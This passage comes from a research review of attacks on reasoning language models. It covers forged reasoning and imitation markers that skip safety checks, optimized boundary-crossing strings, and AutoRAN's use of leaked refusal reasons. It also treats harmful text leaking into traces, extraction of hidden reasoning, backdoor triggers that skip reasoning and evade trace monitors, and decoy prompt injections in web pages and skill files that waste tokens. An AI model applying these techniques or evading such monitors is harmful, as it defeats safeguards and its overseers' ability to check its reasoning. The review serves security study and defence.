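They also call forged reasoning alone "essentially inert", which may be too strong. If a model complies with one plain request in 1,000 and forged reasoning multiplies the odds of compliance by ten, compliance rises from 0.1% to about 1%, which a test of 100 requests could easily miss. If an answer opening has already raised compliance to 20%, the same tenfold increase in the odds raises it to 71%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rise from 19% to 65% is roughly an eightfold increase in the odds. Forged reasoning could therefore have had much the same effect on the odds with and without the opening, but raised compliance enough to notice only with the opening.

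The forgery's style may also matter. The old chat model wrote numbered plans, and the study's design did nothing to make them sound like the three target models' reasoning. Ye and colleagues' forgeries mostly failed once they no longer sounded like the target model.

### Making the reasoning look finished

In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), Chen and colleagues forged a short verdict that the request is allowed and put it between imitation markers in the user's message, which made the safety check look finished.

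The evaluation covered 1,883 harmful requests from five benchmarks and averaged the verdicts of four automated judges. On AdvBench, the attack succeeded on about 72% of requests to gpt-oss-20b and 93% of requests to gpt-oss-120b. Both models had refused all of these requests when asked directly. Raising the reasoning effort did not protect the models, perhaps because they never begin the reasoning that the setting is supposed to lengthen.

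Two variations raised the success rate on the smaller model above 90%:

- **Rewording the request.** A helper model made the request resemble the harmless questions that overcautious models tend to refuse. Success on gpt-oss-20b rose to 91%, but the average harm score hardly changed, from 54.5 to 55.7 out of 100. Many of the additional successes must have been fairly mild.
- **Forging a plan.** The researchers replaced the verdict with a detailed plan for the harmful task. Success was about 92%, and the average harm score rose to 70.

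The plan gives the attacker some control over what the answer contains, much as the forged work in H-CoT does.

Results varied across five other open-weight models. TARS and SafeChain, which were trained to reason about safety, refused every direct request, but the forged verdict succeeded on 83% of requests to TARS and 97% of requests to SafeChain. It succeeded on only 0% to 4% of requests to Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which apparently can still refuse after skipping its reasoning. It also scored low on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but three of the five published scores for those two models are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The forged plan was the most effective of Chen and colleagues' attacks on all five models.

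### Very different results on the same models

Comparing studies of the gpt-oss models helps explain why forged reasoning works in some experiments and fails in others. The most useful additional evidence comes from *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), which tested 23 kinds of prefill, with five versions of each, on 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful on a request if any attempt produced a response that two judge models both considered strongly helpful.

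| What the researchers supplied | Where | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged work in the style of H-CoT (Chen and colleagues) | User's message, no markers | gpt-oss-20b | 5% |
| Forged verdict in the model's own style (Ye and colleagues) | User's message, no markers | gpt-oss-20b | Over 80% |
| Empty reasoning (Chen and colleagues) | User's message, imitation markers | gpt-oss-20b | 6% |
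| Forged verdict (Chen and colleagues) | User's message, imitation markers | gpt-oss-20b | 67% |
| General-purpose prefills (Struppek and colleagues) | Start of the real trace | gpt-oss-120b | 25% |
| Imitation of the model's own safety check (Struppek and colleagues) | Real trace | gpt-oss-120b | 92% |
| Empty reasoning and the start of an answer (Struppek and colleagues) | Real trace and answer | gpt-oss-120b | At least 99% |

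The teams used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, so only large differences between their results are meaningful. Write access to the reasoning trace does not by itself determine whether an attack succeeds. Struppek and colleagues had this access and made 115 attempts per request, but their general-purpose prefills succeeded on only a quarter of requests. The model usually wrote that its policy did not allow the request, and then refused. Ye and colleagues did far better with an ordinary chat message that copied the model's style.

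Closing the reasoning is not enough either. An empty block with imitation markers had a 6% success rate, so most of the success of Chen and colleagues' attack came from the forged verdict. An empty trace became highly effective when Struppek and colleagues also began the answer, which fits the explanation based on unfinished sentences. When Brůna and colleagues used forged reasoning alone, it lacked the advantages of copying the target's style and beginning the answer.

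Some models, including recent Qwen reasoning models, mostly kept reasoning when Struppek and colleagues inserted an early end-of-reasoning marker. Imitating the model's own reasoning about harm succeeded on 54.8% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking, and on 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short after the imitation.

The studies also counted success differently. Chen and colleagues judged only the final answer, while Struppek and colleagues also counted harmful material in the trace, even if the model went on to refuse. Most of the harmful material from DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and the Qwen3 models appeared in the trace. An attacker who can read the trace would not care about the refusal, but the success rates for these models would be lower if only the final answer counted.

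Repeated attempts also explain part of the totals. With all 23 kinds of prefill combined, success approached 100% on nearly every model. But the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response to 83% of the requests when the researchers tried each one 115 times without a prefill.

An attacker who skips the reasoning gets a less capable model. gpt-oss-120b normally scores 96.2% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but it lost between 10 and 54 percentage points when its reasoning was skipped, depending on the prefill. With the imitation safety check it lost only 4.8 points, and its harmful answers were longer. The harmful requests in Struppek and colleagues' tests mostly called for factual knowledge, so skipping the reasoning might work less well on tasks that need several steps of technical work.

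### A parsing fault or a learned habit?

Imitation markers could succeed because of a simple software fault. Before a model reads a message, a program converts the text to tokens. If a user types text that looks like a control token and the program converts it to the real one, the model can treat what follows as being outside the user's turn. Developers can fix this by removing such text or converting it to ordinary tokens.

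The strings that Chen and colleagues found by optimization suggest that the problem goes deeper. The researchers used the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect the output, to find a string s that maximizes

log p(start-of-answer marker | request + s)

The strings contained no control tokens, so the program correctly passed each one to the model as the user's text. The model itself was then likely to start its answer next, a tendency that must come from training. On gpt-oss-20b, these strings succeeded on 67% to 75% of requests, depending on the benchmark. The search needs the model's weights and took about 14 minutes per request.

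One of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with this. When control tokens were filtered out of the input, the optimized strings succeeded on only 21% to 27% of StrongREJECT requests, depending on the judge. A filter should not affect strings that contain no control tokens, and the paper does not explain the drop. Odd strings can also be found that provoke many kinds of output, so the search shows that a model can cross the boundary without markers, but not that it often does.

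Chen and colleagues also asked gpt-oss-20b in plain language to reason as little as possible before answering. As measured by the StrongREJECT judge, this succeeded on 38% to 50% of requests against three defenses that had reduced the original attack's success rate to less than 5%. Two of the defenses removed or disabled markers in the input, and the third rejected any response without a complete reasoning stage.

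Illendula and colleagues found a similar sign in November 2026. They gave three open-weight models a fictional customer database and rules against sharing it, then put short forged thoughts in the user's message. GLM-5.3-Flash leaked data in 13.4% of runs when imitation markers surrounded the thoughts, compared with 3.8% without them. The markers imitated an older format that the GLM-5 generation no longer uses to separate its reasoning. The model may have kept an association with the old markers, although the researchers say this needs more study. The markers raised the leak rate less on Qwen3.8-27B (from 9.8% to 13.5%) and made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

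Chen and colleagues fed gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning back to it as user input, with the same tokens in the same positions, and its next-token predictions did not change. They present this as evidence that the model cannot tell forged reasoning from its own. But any language model has to make identical predictions when it receives an identical sequence, so the test reveals little about gpt-oss-20b in particular.

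In another test, they wrote two forged traces for each of 50 harmful requests, one favoring compliance and one favoring refusal. When they copied the internal activations from the refusing trace into a run with the compliant trace, the model refused all 50 times. The answer therefore depended on the content of the forged reasoning. Forged reasoning with a factual error also led the model to the wrong answer on 16 of 20 general-knowledge questions, so the effect is not limited to safety.

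Tests on closed models are a further check, because users of these models cannot insert real control tokens. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that forged plans succeeded on 65% of 100 requests to GPT-5.4-nano, 47% to GPT-5 and 38% to Claude Opus 4.8. These rates need some caution, because an answer counted as harmful if it scored above 10 out of 100, and the average score on Opus 4.8 was only 14. The paper also gives no rates for the same requests without an attack.

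### Do larger models recover better?

Yang, Lee and colleagues inserted harmful requests into the reasoning traces of models working on harmless problems. The smallest model in each family resisted best, although a more capable model might be expected to notice that an inserted thought does not belong. The researchers paired each of 200 HarmBench requests with one of ten short arguments for answering it. A judge then checked whether the model answered the harmful request, refused it, or dealt only with the original problem.

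The smallest models, in a range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, were also the most likely to return to the original problem. The researchers had seen the same pattern with harmless distractions. When they started a trace with the first tenth of reasoning about an unrelated problem, the smallest R1 model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The larger models were more likely to continue the reasoning they were given. An instruction to watch for mistakes made almost no difference.

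von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reached a different conclusion on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model first solved a problem correctly. The researchers then cut its trace at one of five points, made one of seven kinds of change, and let the model finish it eight times. The changes included a false fact, a passage from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated train of thought. Most models usually still reached the right answer, and larger models did so more often.

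Von Recum and colleagues usually changed only the latest step, so the model could return to its own sound reasoning from earlier in the trace. Yang, Lee and colleagues replaced the beginning, so the model had only the user's message to help it recover. As this difference would suggest, early changes did more damage than late ones in von Recum and colleagues' tests. Those tests used only problems that every model could solve and included no harmful requests, so the results provide little evidence about whether larger models would resist a jailbreak.

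Later tests give no reason to expect larger models to resist jailbreaks better. Struppek and colleagues found that models of different sizes were similarly vulnerable in most families, and that in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family the larger models were easier to attack. Chen and colleagues' forged verdict also worked better on gpt-oss-120b than on gpt-oss-20b.

### Why developers cannot patch a released model

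A company that runs a closed model can respond to a new attack by retraining the model, filtering what users send, or refusing prefills, as some providers now do. Because the company runs the only copies, the change reaches every user, including the attacker.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up that control. Withdrawing the model doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to install it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that it could not impose new safeguards on determined attackers. According to Chen and colleagues, Hugging Face listed about 6.6 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 3.5 million of gpt-oss-120b by March 2026, though one person can download a model more than once.

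The attacker also runs the software around the model, and so can remove input filters, output filters and rules about who may write in the trace. The only protection left is what the developer trained into the weights before release. The attacker can test it for weaknesses privately, for as long as they like, and any attack that succeeds will keep working on that version.

Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can still filter messages and block prefills, but they do not always do so. When Chen and colleagues sent their forged verdict to gpt-oss through a commercial host, the attack succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests to the smaller model and 96% of those to the larger one.

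An attacker who has a model's weights can also edit them to remove refusals, a technique known as abliteration. This takes more work than prefilling, but it means that even a model that resisted every prefill would not be secure. Struppek and colleagues gave models altered in this way five attempts at each request, with no prefill, and success ranged from 78% for Qwen3-Next Thinking to 98% for gpt-oss-120b. They also had GPT-5.2 compare the best answers from each method. It chose the prefilled answers in 87% of comparisons for gpt-oss-120b, but the altered models' answers in 86% and 92% for the two Qwen3-Next models.

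## Does showing the reasoning help attackers?

An attacker who can read a model's reasoning trace, but not write in it, learns more than they would from a refusal alone. That information has helped attackers less than one might expect, because most attacks that use it also work without it. The stronger reason to hide a trace is that it can itself contain harmful material.

### What a trace reveals

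A bare refusal tells an attacker only that the attempt failed. Suppose a model refuses 98% of an attacker's prompts. On average, each yes-or-no outcome then carries

H = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

of information, out of a possible maximum of one bit. The attacker cannot tell whether a small change to the prompt would have worked or whether the approach was hopeless.

A reasoning trace often gives the reason for a refusal, such as the phrase that triggered it or the rule the model applied. It can also show how close the model came to complying. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels the sentences of reasoning traces, describes traces in which a model suppresses an initial refusal, rationalizes helping and then breaks the harmful task into steps. This shift is gradual in some models and abrupt in others. An attacker who sees that a model almost complied before refusing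 knows that the prompt is worth refining.

The trace also gives attackers samples of the model's style, which Kuo and colleagues imitated for H-CoT. An attacker can sometimes get such samples from a related model instead.

Sometimes the reasoning alone gives attackers the information they want. *TRACE* (2026), another benchmark, includes a case in which Qwen3-8B received a request about drug testing. Its reasoning contained detailed ways to cheat the test, but the model then refused the request in its answer.

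### Refining an attack with leaked reasons

Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRAN*, built a program that reads a target's reasons for refusing and adjusts its next prompt to answer them. The program relies on a helper model, a version of Qwen3-8B whose refusals someone has removed. The helper writes rough reasoning for the harmful task and turns it into a prompt with an innocent pretext, such as teaching. This first prompt uses no information from the target. The next step depends on the reply:

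- If the target refuses without showing any reasoning, the program starts again with a different pretext.
- If the target refuses and shows its reasoning, the helper looks for the target's concerns and adds a justification that addresses them.
- If the target answers but does not give enough harmful help, the helper makes the prompt's aim more explicit.

The program makes up to ten attempts per request, each in a new conversation. Liang and colleagues tested it on 154 requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The helper also judged the answers, so the researchers had other models judge them again. The ranges below cover the three sets of requests.

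| Model | Success, judged by the helper | Success, judged by GPT-4o | Success, judged by LLaMA Guard | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100% | 94–100% | 72–87% | 1.00–1.06 |
| o4-mini | 100% | 96–100% | 86–96% | 1.35–1.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 88–98% | 62–82% | 1.02–1.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 92–96% | 66–71% | 1.56–1.76 |

Stricter judges gave lower scores partly because the answers were often outlines rather than finished products. The attack also did much worse in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, especially against the newer Claude 4 Sonnet.

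The trace seems to play a small part, because nearly every attack on o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded at the first attempt, before the program had any reasoning to read. Liang and colleagues then tested the other two models with the trace hidden, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Requests | o4-mini, trace shown | o4-mini, trace hidden | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trace shown | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trace hidden |
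|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 100% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| StrongREJECT | 96.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| HarmBench | 100% | 96% | 92% | 86% |

Across both models, hiding the trace reduced the number of successful attacks from 297 to 285 out of 308. The average number of queries rose slightly but stayed below two. On HarmBench, 28% of the successful attacks on o4-mini had used its reasons for refusing, but hiding those reasons lowered the success rate by only 4 percentage points, so the attacking program could evidently succeed without them in most of those cases.

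Liang and colleagues conclude that transparent reasoning creates a critical weakness. Their test supports a more modest claim, at least for models this easy to attack. Seeing the trace might help an attacker more against a model that resists the first few attempts, but they did not test one.

The researchers also tried to explain why AutoRAN's first prompt works so well. For ten harmful requests, they measured how likely Qwen3-8B was to start its trace with a given passage about safety or with one about the task. With the plain request, the typical probability per token was 0.43 for the safety passage and 0.02 for the task passage. With AutoRAN's prompt, it was 0.08 for the safety passage and 0.41 for the task passage. But the safety passages came from the model's responses to the plain requests, and the task passages from its responses to AutoRAN's prompts, so each passage was bound to be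 more likely under the prompt that produced it. The measurement confirms that the attack changes how the model begins to reason, but it cannot show whether the imitation reasoning or the innocent pretext is responsible.

### A longer trace has more to leak

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, studied what a trace exposes as it gets longer. They tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached the limit, they made it answer, and when it tried to stop early, they prompted it to continue. They measured robustness, the share of attacks that the model resisted, first on only the final answers, as if the trace were hidden, and then on only the traces.

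| Test | Robustness of the answer as reasoning grew | Robustness of the trace as reasoning grew |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Rose from about 35% to 75% (QwQ-32B) | Fell from about 90% to below 20% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
| Extracting a secret from the prompt | Rose from about 60% to 80% (QwQ-32B) | Fell by roughly 60% (R1-Qwen-14B) |
| Harmful requests | Stayed at about 70% (Qwen3-8B) | Fell by 20% to 40% (several models) |

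The results in the first column agree with an earlier OpenAI study, which found that more reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to several kinds of attack. For harmful requests, however, more reasoning brought no clear benefit even with the trace hidden. The researchers call the decline in the second column an inverse scaling law, meaning that more computation makes the result worse.

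They explain it with a simple probability argument. If every token in the trace has at least a probability p of exposing something harmful, whatever came before it, the chance that a trace of L tokens exposes something is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for a trace of 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

Adding tokens to a trace can't remove what it has already exposed, so the total risk cannot fall. But it approaches 100% only if the risk per token never drops to zero. A model that decides early to refuse may write only harmless text from then on. If the risk in the example ended after the first 1,000 tokens, the total would stay at 9.5% however long the trace became. Ri and colleagues found that models usually settle on an outcome early, so this could happen in practice.

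The two columns differ in what counts as a failure. The model writes the same text whether or not anyone sees it, and no attacker in this experiment read the trace and tried again. So the inverse scaling law also doesn't mean that displaying a trace makes a model behave worse.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that how much the second column matters depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who uses prompt injection wants to change what the model does, and gains little if the injected instruction only appears in its reasoning. But someone who wants a password or instructions for a weapon succeeds as soon as the text appears in a visible trace, and preventing this is the clearest security benefit of hiding the trace.

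### Is hiding the trace enough?

Hiding a reasoning trace does not stop the model from acting on it. Some reasoning models can call outside tools while they reason, so an attack may cause harm before the model produces an answer to inspect. Wu, Xiang and colleagues simulated this by telling open-weight models that they could call tools in their traces. As the limit on reasoning rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness to prompt injection fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so this is only preliminary evidence about commercial agents.

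Other attacks do not require access to the trace. *SAGE-CoT*, an anonymous paper submitted to ICLR 2026, describes one in which the target model helps write the instructions for decoding a disguised request. This attack is more similar to the cipher attacks than to AutoRAN. The paper compares it with H-CoT on 50 AdvBench requests, using GPT-4o as the judge. For models that hide their reasoning, the researchers gave H-CoT the model's final answers instead.

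| Model | Trace available to the attacker | H-CoT | SAGE-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | No | 54% | 78% |
| o3-mini | No | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | No | 36% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 92% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 70% | 94% |

H-CoT had an average success rate of 85% on the models with visible traces and 59% on those that hide them. Most of this difference probably comes from the models themselves rather than from hiding the reasoning, since SAGE-CoT, which doesn't use the trace, shows a similar gap (95% and 75%), and all three models that hide their traces are OpenAI's. GPT-5 was the most resistant, and SAGE-CoT's success rate against it fell to 33% on requests from StrongREJECT.

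Attackers can sometimes recover reasoning that a provider hides. Wu, Xiang and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants extracted reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reports on research that recovered hidden reasoning from the commercial services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including hazardous information from cases where the model had safely refused in its final answer.

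### What users and outside researchers lose

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic made the raw reasoning trace visible when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. In *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the company explained that seeing the reasoning makes answers easier to understand and check, and that contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers had helped the company's researchers identify possible deception. Anthropic also warned that attackers might use the trace to design better jailbreaks, and said it would reconsider showing the trace in future models. In the meantime, it would cut off the visible trace in rare cases where the reasoning contained potentially harmful material, such as information about cyberattacks or dangerous weapons.

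This compromise addresses the leak that Wu, Xiang and colleagues measured. It leaves the model's reasons for an ordinary refusal visible, but those reasons added little to AutoRAN's success on the same model. Its main weakness is that it works only if the provider's software recognizes the harmful material in time.

According to the research that Schneier quoted, leading providers were hiding their models' reasoning by August 2026, both to limit leaks and to protect intellectual property. OpenAI cited competitive advantage when it hid o1's traces. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want rivals to train their models on its reasoning. As a developer who builds software on these models, he was unhappy with the decision. Protecting intellectual property has little to do with jailbreaks, so a provider with this motive may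 keep its traces hidden even if doing so hardly slows attackers down.

A provider that hides reasoning traces from users can still run automated monitors on them, and the monitors work just as well. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, argues for monitors that read traces and flag suspicious behavior. It considers these monitors a useful extra layer of safety even if a trace does not fully represent how the model reached its answer.

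Outside researchers don't have this access to the reasoning. *HarmThoughts* notes that two models can give similarly safe-looking answers after very different reasoning. One might recognize the harm at once, while the other plans the harmful task in detail and stops only at the end. Someone who sees only the refusals cannot tell which model is closer to failing. A summary of the reasoning may help, but the researcher has to trust the provider's choice of what to leave out.

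Providers can instead give selected outsiders access to the raw reasoning traces. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in which developers shared internal models and their raw traces under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant similar access where this is proportionate to a specific safety question. These arrangements keep the traces from anonymous attackers, but only a few evaluators get access, and only if the developer agrees.

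Besides helping outsiders check refusals, access to a model's reasoning could help them notice if models begin to reason by other means. The same paper argues that the most immediate outward sign would be the disappearance of readable reasoning from the interfaces developers use, which outsiders cannot notice if a model's traces are already hidden. The issue became more pressing in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model would make it reveal less of its thinking. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, both attackers and the provider's own monitors will have less to read.

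## Can attackers make a model think too long or too little?

Attackers can do both, usually to raise costs, cause delays or leave the user without an answer rather than to obtain harmful content. Hiding the reasoning trace does not prevent these attacks, because someone pays for the reasoning tokens whether or not anyone reads them.

The idea of manipulating how much computation a model does is older than reasoning models. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, traces it to translation software and other systems whose workload depends on the input. Reasoning models give attackers a much wider range to exploit because the same model may write a hundred tokens or tens of thousands before it answers.

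### A decoy in the reading material

Suppose a user asks a model a question and the model looks up a web page to answer it. An attacker has added a long puzzle to the page, along with a plausible reason for the model to solve it. The model works through the puzzle in its reasoning trace, then answers the user's question correctly. The answer may be slow, but it looks normal to the user.

*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) introduced this attack, a form of prompt injection. The attacker tries to alter a source that the model uses to answer a question so that the model writes as many reasoning tokens as possible on average, while its answer stays much the same. The researchers chose a type of puzzle, had a language model write variations on it, and kept the ones that produced the longest reasoning.

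How hard a puzzle is for people was a poor guide to how long models reasoned about it. Across o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 reasoning tokens on average, while a simple Sudoku took 21,080. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that length depends on whether the model can check its own steps. A Sudoku has many small steps with clear rules, so the model can find a mistake, go back and try again. On an olympiad problem, it may not be able to tell whether a step is right, so it has less to go back over. The gap varied by model, with o1 using more than three times as many tokens on the Sudoku as on the olympiad problems, and R1 only about a third more.

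In most tests, the researchers used planning problems called Markov decision processes, which require many rounds of simple arithmetic. They tested nine models with a decoy that fits any document. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for five of the models on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and on murder mysteries that need several steps of deduction.

| Model | SQuAD, normal | SQuAD, attacked | Mysteries, normal | Mysteries, attacked |
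|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 | 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 | 7,710 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 | 4,450 (20×) | 380 | 710 (2×) |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 | 5,770 (6×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 | 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 | 5,680 (5×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 | 2,870 (20×) | 670 | 1,810 (3×) |

Under attack, o1 wrote about the same amount in both tests. The slowdown factor is much larger on SQuAD because the questions are easy and normally need little reasoning, so token counts are a better guide to the damage.

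Answers rarely mentioned the decoy. Accuracy usually changed by less than 10 percentage points in either direction, although Claude 3.7's accuracy on the mysteries fell from 80% to 66%. A user would probably not notice one more wrong answer.

Decoys also worked on models other than the one they were tuned on. Decoys tuned on o1 made R1's reasoning 12 times as long, slightly more than the 10.5 times achieved by decoys tuned on R1 itself. Decoys tuned on the smaller o1-mini made o1's reasoning only 2.9 times as long. A lower reasoning effort setting reduced the effect but did not prevent it. At low effort, the decoys still raised o1's token count from 350 to 4,940.

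Coding agents read a lot of material that strangers wrote, so Kumar and colleagues also hid decoys in documentation, code and skill files (instructions that teach an agent a task). Poisoned skill files multiplied reasoning tokens by 12.7 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, by 4.3 in Codex running GPT-5.4, and by 2.8 in Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. Every finished program still passed its tests. Some agents also wrote extra programs to solve the decoy, so the reasoning counts understate the total increase in tokens. Claude Code's non-reasoning output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545.

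Newer models have not become more resistant. Under the same kind of attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

Other researchers have placed the decoy elsewhere. *CODE* (2026) plants contradictions in the database a model retrieves its sources from. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) puts text where a robot's camera will see it. A delay matters more there because the robot has to react to its surroundings. *BadThink* (2025) needs access to the model's training, where it plants a hidden trigger that lengthens the reasoning without changing the answer.

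### Who pays

At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 1,000 reasoning tokens cost $0.01 and 21,080 cost about $0.21. Over 100,000 queries, the bill rises from $1,000 to $21,080.

The person asking the question seldom pays this cost directly, since most chatbots are free or charge a flat subscription. A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model pays the provider for every token. A provider that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, covers the cost. Developers who use a model through an API pay their own bills, and if the decoy uses up their token limit, they may pay for an incomplete or empty response.

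Other users pay by waiting. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, simulated a service in which 10% of the requests were malicious and no response could exceed about 32,000 tokens. The malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the service could handle. If a share m of requests is malicious and each takes r times as long as an ordinary one, their share of the total time is

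mr / (mr + 1 − m)

With m = 0.1, a share of 64.3% means r is about 16. An attacker who controls a small part of the traffic can therefore slow down everyone else, which is called a denial-of-service attack.

### Problems that cannot be solved

An attacker can also send expensive prompts directly. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Overthink*, built a program that breaks mathematics problems until they no longer make sense. It splits each problem into its premises and its question, then swaps parts between problems, deletes premises or adds unrelated ones. Like AE-CoT, the program builds each new batch from the best of the last, a method known as genetic search. The score is

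f = α × (length of the reasoning) + (1 − α) × (number of hesitation words)

where the program measures both quantities relative to the rest of the batch, and α sets the balance between them. The attacker sees only the model's replies and needs about 60 queries per model.

The paper's headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase, compares only the longest replies DeepSeek-R1 gave on one set of competition problems (467 tokens before and 12,206 after). Increases in average length ranged from 1.3-fold for Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple word problems to about 25-fold for R1 on the competition problems. An existing set of problems with a premise removed by hand had already raised R1's average from 355 tokens to 4,323 without a search, and the search roughly doubled that to 8,817.

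Counting hesitation words as well as length seemed to help the search find longer replies. In one test, replies averaged 18,315 tokens with α at 0.7, but only 6,258 when the program scored length alone. This is surprising, since the second search was aimed only at length. Wang, Cao and colleagues think that scoring length alone gets the search stuck on answers that are merely wordy, but the search was also small enough for chance to have affected the result.

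An attacker can save money by running the search on a small model. Problems evolved on the open-weight Qwen3-14B increased the average length of the four larger models' replies to between 2.3 and 8.1 times normal on simple word problems. These factors are rough because the paper gives two different normal lengths for the same models and problem set.

These results are consistent with the Sudoku explanation. Although a broken problem has no solution to verify, a model can check each attempt against the stated premises, find that it fails, and start again, so a broken problem can prolong reasoning just as a Sudoku can.

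Broken problems are easier to spot than decoys, because they read strangely and the attacker has to submit each one. Liu and colleagues addressed the strangeness by training a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts. Waiting for very long replies would have slowed training, so they rewarded the model based on the reply length that a small classifier predicted from the target's internal activations. Across ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the prompts produced replies averaging 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as long as replies to ordinary queries. Detectors that used only the prompt caught 0.2% of them.

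Such prompts may not work well as decoys. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb against o1 in their own setting, where the model must also answer a user's question, o1's reasoning grew only slightly and half of the content in its answers strayed from the question.

### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Reasoning interruption wastes the user's time even when the model stops quickly. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes returned an empty answer when the prompt contained reasoning from a simple arithmetic problem. The paper attributed this to R1 producing its end-of-reasoning marker too early.

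Cui and Zuo (2025), in *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models*, showed that the marker was missing. R1 wrote nothing more when they asked it to continue from one of these stalled traces, but it wrote a normal answer when they added the marker. The model had finished reasoning but never moved on to answering.

They then built an attack that does produce the marker too early. The rest of the reasoning spills into the space for the answer and can fill it up to the length limit. The injected text is 109 tokens long, whereas the earlier attack needed more than 2,000. Under the best conditions for the attacker, the attack kept the correct answer out of the response in an average of 96.33% of cases on questions from three standard tests. It works better when the developer allows only a short answer. The researchers also showed selected examples of a jailbreak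 variant, in which harmful text from the reasoning spills into the visible answer in the same way.

The method depends on details of R1's software. The marker that worked on DeepSeek's own service failed on copies of the model hosted by other companies, where a different marker worked. Cui and Zuo suggest checking the output for stray markers and instructing the model to ignore them.

### Too little reasoning, or the wrong kind

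Cutting a model's reasoning short can make it easier to attack in other ways. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study, found that more reasoning made o1-preview and o1-mini more robust. It also tested an attack that first shortens the reasoning.

Human testers had found a prompt that shortened a model's reasoning, and Zaremba and colleagues called the method "Think Less". They combined it with 64 examples of the behavior the attacker wanted, such as giving a wrong answer to a sum. On o1-mini, the combination was much more effective than the examples alone. The advantage was smaller on o1-preview, whose reasoning it shortened less. The researchers note that a provider can watch for unusually short reasoning, but that would be a weak signal by itself, since easy questions also need little reasoning.

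An attacker who can influence training has a more reliable method. *To Think or Not to Think* (2025) describes models with a hidden trigger that makes them skip reasoning. Without the trigger they reason normally, so someone could publish such a model as an improved version of R1 and users would see nothing wrong. The experiments covered only open-weight models. According to *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of these hidden triggers, a related version works through text added to the prompt, without retraining. The survey also notes that monitors designed to find faults in a reasoning trace are useless when there is no trace. A monitor that watches for high costs would miss the attack too, because skipping the reasoning saves money.

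But long reasoning does not always protect a model. Zaremba and colleagues noticed that models sometimes got stuck in unproductive reasoning, which the researchers called "nerd sniping". At each reasoning-effort level except the lowest, they compared the 5% of attacks that led to the most reasoning with attacks that led to typical amounts. The top 5% succeeded more often on average.

This comparison does not show that the extra reasoning caused the failures, because a confusing prompt could both prolong the reasoning and make the model more likely to comply. The same doubt applies to the proposal that long harmless reasoning weakens refusal. But the researchers saw an automated attacker independently discover distraction as a tactic, so a decoy meant to waste money could sometimes help a jailbreak too.

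### What the defenses cost

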